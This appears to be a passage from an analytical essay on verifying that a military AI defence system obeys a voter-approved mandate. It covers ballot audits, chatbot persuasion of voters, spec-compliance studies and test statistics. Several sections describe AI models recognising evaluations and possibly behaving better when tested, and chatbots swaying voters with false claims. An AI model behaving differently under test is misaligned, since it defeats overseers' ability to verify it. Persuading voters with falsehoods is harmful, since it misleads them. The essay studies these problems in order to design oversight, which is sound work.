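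Or suppose two missiles are heading for two towns and A has one interceptor left. The mandate permits either launch but does not specify which town to save, and doing nothing would be the worst choice. Acting on a prediction of what the public wants would be less objectionable here, because voters have already authorised either launch. But the prediction would tend to favour the town with more friends and relatives among the voters. The panel could avoid this by setting an order of priority before any attack, for example by the number of people in danger.

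## How compliance with a mandate could be checked

State A's voters could approve a well-drafted mandate and still not know whether anyone was obeying it. They would have to check that people voted freely and officials counted the votes correctly, that engineers turned the text into the system's rules and training without changing its meaning, and that the system and its officers then followed the mandate. Each check needs its own evidence, because voters can't judge the software from an honest count.

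### Auditing the count

The count is the easiest part to check if people voted on paper. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and examine them by hand until they have strong enough evidence that the announced winner won, or until they have counted every ballot. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong outcome uncorrected, for example 5 percent. Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

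One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. If the announced result is 60 percent in favour, each yes ballot in the sample multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each no ballot multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Officials stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5 percent. In a tied vote the two multipliers average 1, so the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. If the announced result is correct, officials need about 150 ballots on average, out of 10 million. If the announced result were 50.2 percent in favour, and correct, they would need about 375,000.

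The audit does not rely on the software that counted the votes, so it works even if nobody trusts the company that supplied the software. But officials must have kept every ballot safe, and they must draw the sample in public, for instance by rolling dice, so that nobody can choose which ballots are checked. The audit also cannot show whether the ministry struck people off the register, or whether a colonel told his conscripts how to vote.

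### Persuasion by the system's owner

Even if voters mark their ballots freely, someone with a stake in the result may have tried to sway their opinions beforehand. The system's supplier has such a stake, and if it also runs a popular chatbot, it can reach millions of voters through private conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) measured how persuasive such conversations can be in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

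In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The AI models moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary crowd workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had picked the issues themselves and could win £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

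The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

Both effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

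This is little comfort if the conversations take place in the week before a vote. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the human groups. Suppose 4.8 million of A's voters favour the measure and 5.2 million oppose it, and the supplier's chatbot talks to a tenth of the opponents just before the vote. If 48 percent of them changed sides, the measure would gain about 250,000 votes and pass with 50.5 percent. Many might change back within months, but the mandate would last two years. Real voters would probably be harder to persuade, because the participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, and the other side would have chatbots too.

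An audit of ballots could not detect any of this. A could bar suppliers from campaigning through their own models and let inspectors pose as voters to see what the chatbots tell people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a developer could also sway a vote by choosing which positions its models will argue for, so the inspectors should ask for arguments for each side and compare the answers. A second vote six months later would be a stronger safeguard, since most of the effect would have worn off by then, but it would take twice as much of voters' time.

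### From the mandate to the software

Engineers turn a mandate into settings, training data and tests, and they could change its meaning in the process without anyone noticing. The best evidence on this comes from chatbots, because some developers publish the specifications their models are meant to follow. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan distinguishes evidence about how a model behaves from evidence about the process that produced it. Process evidence might include the name of the employee responsible for adherence, an audit of the training data for hidden loyalties, or a hardware signature proving that a model is running on its published instructions.

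Three studies have tested how models behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on the company's behalf. *BMMS*, by Rhodes and Singer (2026) of the company Confidential Core AI, looked separately at the rules that a specification treats as hard constraints.

| Study | Test | Result on the developer's own specification |
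|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 20 prompts for each of 118 statements, with each developer's own model as judge | Complied: Anthropic 82%, OpenAI 76%, Google 64% |
| Guo and Wolfe | 596 everyday prompts, with an OpenAI model as judge | Complied: from 72% (GPT-4o) to 89% (GPT-5 Thinking) |
| Rhodes and Singer | Hard constraints only, with prompts ranging from direct requests to adversarial pressure and an Anthropic model as judge | Violated: Claude Haiku 0 of 88, Claude Sonnet 3 of 87, GPT-4o 58 of 160 |

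These figures don't show how often models break rules in ordinary use, and they are hard to compare. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately mixed easy and hard prompts, while Guo and Wolfe avoided trick questions and warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-4o is 16 months older than the version of the specification that Rhodes and Singer used. On a matched set of tests, GPT-4o violated 41.5 percent of hard constraints and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7 percent. None of the three studies covers the leading models of autumn 2026. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, so any rules against helping people build weapons probably went untested.

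The measured violation rate depends heavily on the judge. When Rhodes and Singer had two other AI models grade a sample of the same answers, GPT-4o's rate fell from 35 percent to 22.5 percent with one and rose to 42.5 percent with the other. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed. On this evidence, an auditor in A could say with some confidence which of two systems follows the mandate better, but not whether either follows it well enough.

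A failed test can also mean the rule is bad. OpenAI's specification told models to offer only generic advice in an emergency, and judges in Ahmed and colleagues' audit marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems systematically in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, and compared the answers of twelve models. Where OpenAI's five models disagreed most with one another, all five broke the company's specification in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. The researchers traced many of these failures to principles that contradict each other. Their three AI judges often disagreed about what the specification required, with agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance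 and 1 is complete agreement.

A could use the same method before its vote by giving the draft mandate to several models and officers and looking for cases where they disagree. That might have exposed the dispute over whether a propeller-driven drone is an "uncrewed missile". Drafters would also have to resist the temptation, described by Chan, to make rules vague or leave out difficult ones so that the results look good. A system can more easily pass a test of whether it "avoids endangering civilians" than meet a limit of two errors per million radar tracks.

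### What a clean test record proves

Suppose A's inspectors run 1,000 independent tests and find no violation. If the system's true rate of violations is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is

(1 − p)^1000,

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. At 95 percent confidence, the clean record therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3 percent. A system with that rate would commit about 300 violations in 100,000 decisions.

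As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/n. To show that the system makes no more than two errors per million tracks, inspectors would need about 1.5 million tests without an error. A computer can simulate that many, but the reliability of the result depends on how realistic the simulated tracks are. Claude Haiku had no violations in 88 tests, but its true violation rate could still be about 3 percent even if the tests were fully independent. They were not, because several covered the same rule.

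The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real situations, but State C would look for situations that nobody had tested. It also assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Suppose the system recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests and always follows the rules when it does. Only the other 100 then show how it normally behaves, and passing them all rules out only violation rates above about 3 percent, or 3,000 violations in 100,000 decisions. If it recognises every test, a perfect score is no evidence of how it behaves in use.

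Software doesn't have to be intelligent to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and cut their emissions during them, and the fraud came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. The worry with language models is that they may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### How well models recognise tests

Current models are good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the probability that a model picks out the test when it compares a random test with a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*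 (2026) found that six models' internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, so a model can tell them apart without saying so.

It is less clear whether models act on this ability, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether they do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. In 2025 Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal awareness of a test and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. In 2026 Knecht and colleagues added or removed a model's own remarks about being in a test and found at most small effects on its answers.

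*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tests models for sabotage and also measures whether they recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that transparency stops being the right remedy at this point. A court could order the maker of a simple sentencing program to disclose how it works, but full access to a frontier model's internals and training logs would not reveal whether its good behaviour in tests was typical. Rost bases his wider argument on his own ratings of six oversight arrangements, and he concedes that those for the most capable systems may simply be badly designed.

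This gives A a reason to rely on records of real use as well as staged tests. Before letting the system fire by itself, the air force could connect it to live radar and record what it would have done about every airliner that passed. If it made no errors over 1.5 million flights, that would be evidence that it meets the limit of two errors per million, at least in peacetime, when nobody is jamming the radar. The software that classifies radar tracks may be too simple to recognise a test, but a language model that advises the commander might be able to.

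### Watching the operators

Testing the software cannot show whether an officer really had time to switch it off. Many legal duties fall on organisations and cannot be tested by questioning a model. Rhodes and Singer estimate that 68 percent of the rules in developers' specifications are ones a model could keep or break in a single response or action, compared with only 25 percent of the rules in financial conduct regulations.

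No single check can both uncover every violation by A's operators and impose consequences for it.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Consequences it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | What the software detected and did, and who approved it | They cover only what their designers chose to record | None |
| Inspectors | Whether the installed software and the crew's habits match the approved ones | They need technical skill and access without warning | Usually recommendations |
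| Legislative committee with clearance | Whether secret policy stays within the mandate | It depends on the ministry for information | Hearings, budget cuts, new laws |
| Courts | Whether an order was lawful | They are slow, and someone with evidence has to sue | Injunctions, damages, punishment |
| Whistleblowers | What the records omit | They risk their careers and may see only part of the picture | None |

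Inspectors can check a system's log by reading a random sample of its entries. If the system made 5,000 decisions in a year and 50 of them broke the mandate, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. The inspectors must draw the sample themselves so that the system's operators cannot influence which entries are checked. Election officials roll dice in public for the same reason when they select ballots to audit. Inspectors cannot tell from a recorded approval, however, whether the officer had 20 seconds or two to look at the radar.

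The checks also depend on one another, as an American surveillance case shows. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law. Secrecy rules stopped him from saying more. Two years later Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked documents showing that the government was collecting millions of Americans' phone records under that interpretation. The government charged him under the Espionage Act. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorised the programme, and Congress soon ended it. The committee had known about the programme but could not start a public debate, and the people who sued relied on the leak to show that the programme covered them.

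So that A's officers don't have to choose between staying silent and leaking, the mandate could give them a legal right to report violations directly to the panel of judges or to a cleared committee. It could also forbid the air force to punish them for reporting.

### What a cleared body can certify in secret

A body of judges, engineers and legislators from both government and opposition could read A's logs in secret and publish its conclusions. A cannot publish the logs themselves, because C would read them too.

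The cleared body could certify that every battery runs the software the panel approved. Engineers can compute a program's digital fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program. The air force would publish the fingerprint on the day of approval, and inspectors would later compare it with the fingerprint of the installed version. C would learn nothing useful from the string. The cleared body could also certify that the secret technical thresholds achieve the public aim, such as the limit on errors, and that every launch without approval was at a permitted kind of target.

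The body should not be able to settle the mandate's meaning in secret. If it decided privately that "missiles" include drones, its certificate would be accurate under a reading that voters had never seen, as happened with the Patriot Act. Its interpretations should be public, though the thresholds can stay secret. Publishing them has a military disadvantage, because C would benefit from knowing that the system may not fire at drones. A's voters could decide beforehand to let the panel withhold an interpretation for, say, 60 days during an attack.

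Refusing a certificate could also reveal information, since if the body refused one during a crisis, C would infer that something was wrong with the shield. Reporting on fixed dates, with a delay of several months, would reduce this danger, but voters would learn of violations late. Voters would also have to trust people whose evidence they could not see. They would have better grounds for trust if the ministry did not choose the body's members and each certificate stated how many had dissented.

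### The audits that exist in 2026

Illinois has gone furthest in law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes beyond similar laws in California and New York by requiring an annual independent third-party audit. The audits begin in January 2028, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements on auditors' access and publication of the results. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the Act protects employees who raise safety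 concerns.

Illinois's audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher penalty is less than 0.6 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. The auditors will check whether a developer complied with the Act, which cannot cover how federal forces use a weapon because a state has no power to regulate that.

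In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). No law obliges either company to keep its promise. Such evaluators could check how a developer turned a specification into training, which is hard to do from outside. They would probably learn little about military use, because Anthropic itself could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

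On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The measures cover how companies govern themselves and give nobody a right to inspect how an army uses their products.

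| Arrangement | Legal force | Does it check military use? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Binding, with fines | No, it regulates developers |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | No, unless the military gives them access |
| White House accord | None | No, it concerns companies' own controls |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | No, the law exempts purely military systems |

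The European code is the only one of the four that makes developers submit their model specifications to a public authority, which Chan identifies as the EU's AI Office. That would help an auditor check a model against its rules, but not against a mandate from voters.

For military AI, the remaining checks are the armed forces' internal reviews, government auditors, congressional committees and the courts. Congress could add more through the defence bill for fiscal 2027. A would therefore need to set up its own checks by law, including a right for inspectors to enter any battery without notice. The mandate could also lapse if the cleared body could not certify compliance by a fixed date. An officer would then once again have to approve each launch, which would leave A with some defence and give the air force a strong reason to open its records.
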